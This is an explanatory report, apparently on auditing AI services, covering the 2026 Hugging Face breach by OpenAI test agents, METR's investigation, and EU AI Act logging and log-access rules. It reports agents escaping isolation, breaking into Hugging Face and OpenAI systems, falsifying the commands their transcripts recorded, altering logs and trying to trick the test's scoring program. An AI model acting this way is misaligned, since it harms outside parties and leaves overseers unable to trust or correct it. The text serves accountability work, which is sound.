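In a live service, the large model's answer doesn't exist until someone calls the model, so the router can't read it in advance. But a dishonest operator could misuse other information, for example by recognising an auditor's account and sending its requests to a better model. To check for this, the auditor could replay the routing decision with only the account changed. Hu and colleagues didn't test this use of replay, and the auditor would need the actual routing program, its settings and its random numbers.

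### Piecing together the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The reconstruction of their route is one of the most detailed published, and it required combining evidence from both companies.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own systems and concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. It couldn't tell which model was behind the agent, and no shared request ID connected its records to OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It identified the probable link to Hugging Face the next day,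 after finding exposed Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and contacting the company to have them replaced.

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a server for software packages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

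Attributing actions to agents was difficult. OpenAI had given many test runs the same Artifactory credential, so the investigators couldn't tell from the credential alone which run had taken an action. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, after an earlier compromise of the same server. The agents also chose their own names on the board, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

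METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in its charts, and the reconstructed times may be slightly wrong. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about the order of two messages sent hours apart, but they can't use the charts to tell which of two agents acted first if both acted almost at once.

The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed them, because the transcripts were already wrong when the system saved them. An operator could compare each transcript with a second record, kept out of the agent's reach on the server that runs the command.

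There was too much text for three people to read, so they assigned much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The program that sorted messages by topic was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to alter logs, so METR combined these categories in its chart. The report's totals and percentages are therefore better evidence of the broad pattern than of any single agent's conduct.

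The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. They spent two days at the company in late July and returned twice in August. The second visit was partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, and the third was to study a more complete set of transcripts, after METR had noted gaps. The data still omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity, and agents had also communicated through other channels. METR couldn't explain why many agents' runs stopped at the same point early on 12 July.

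OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is useful evidence, but it is not fully independent, because METR relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI's analysis drew on METR's work.

### What European law requires operators to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates.

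The article doesn't list particular log fields for most systems. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

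The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A draft international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, may fill in some of the detail. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Following the standard is voluntary, but if the European Commission formally recognises a European version for this purpose, companies that comply with that version will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

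None of the three articles mentions the choice of experts inside a model. A regulator could argue that a routing trace is relevant to identifying a risk, but this would be a broad reading of Article 12. An operator could reply that the input, output and model version are enough. Keeping full traces for six months would also be expensive, since a very busy service could need tens of petabytes of storage.

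The duties may also fall on a company that can't see the routing. Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool that uses another company's MoE model over the internet. The firm is the provider of the high-risk system and controls the logs of requests, tool calls and decisions, but only the model's developer could record which experts the model used. The logging duties for high-risk systems don't apply to the developer just because someone else built such a system on its model. Article 25 does require the firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. They could include routing records in that agreement, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

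### Who may read the logs

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority that gives reasons can demand the logs a provider controls. Researchers, journalists and customers have no general right to these logs. A person affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role under Article 86, and may be entitled to a copy of their own personal data under data protection law, but neither right gives them the complete log.

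Outside investigators with no legal right of access have to accept the operator's terms. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and excluded some related events, including the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

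METR took no payment apart from free access to models. It acknowledges knowing that it risked discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't face the same pressure.

Access to logs alone may also not be enough. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The records of a single request can't show whether training played a part.

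A company can base access to a record on how much it reveals. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and answers out of traces unless the operator opts in, and warns that they are likely to contain personal information. Engineers can still use the rest of the trace to count fallbacks or find a misconfigured pool. But an auditor needs the exact tokens to recompute a path. The operator could encrypt the tokens, store them separately under the response ID, and release them only for an approved investigation.

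Full routing traces need the same protection. Expert loads reveal less, but they still carried a weak signal about cancer in RouteScan's privacy test, so an operator should at least remove account names before letting all its engineers read them.
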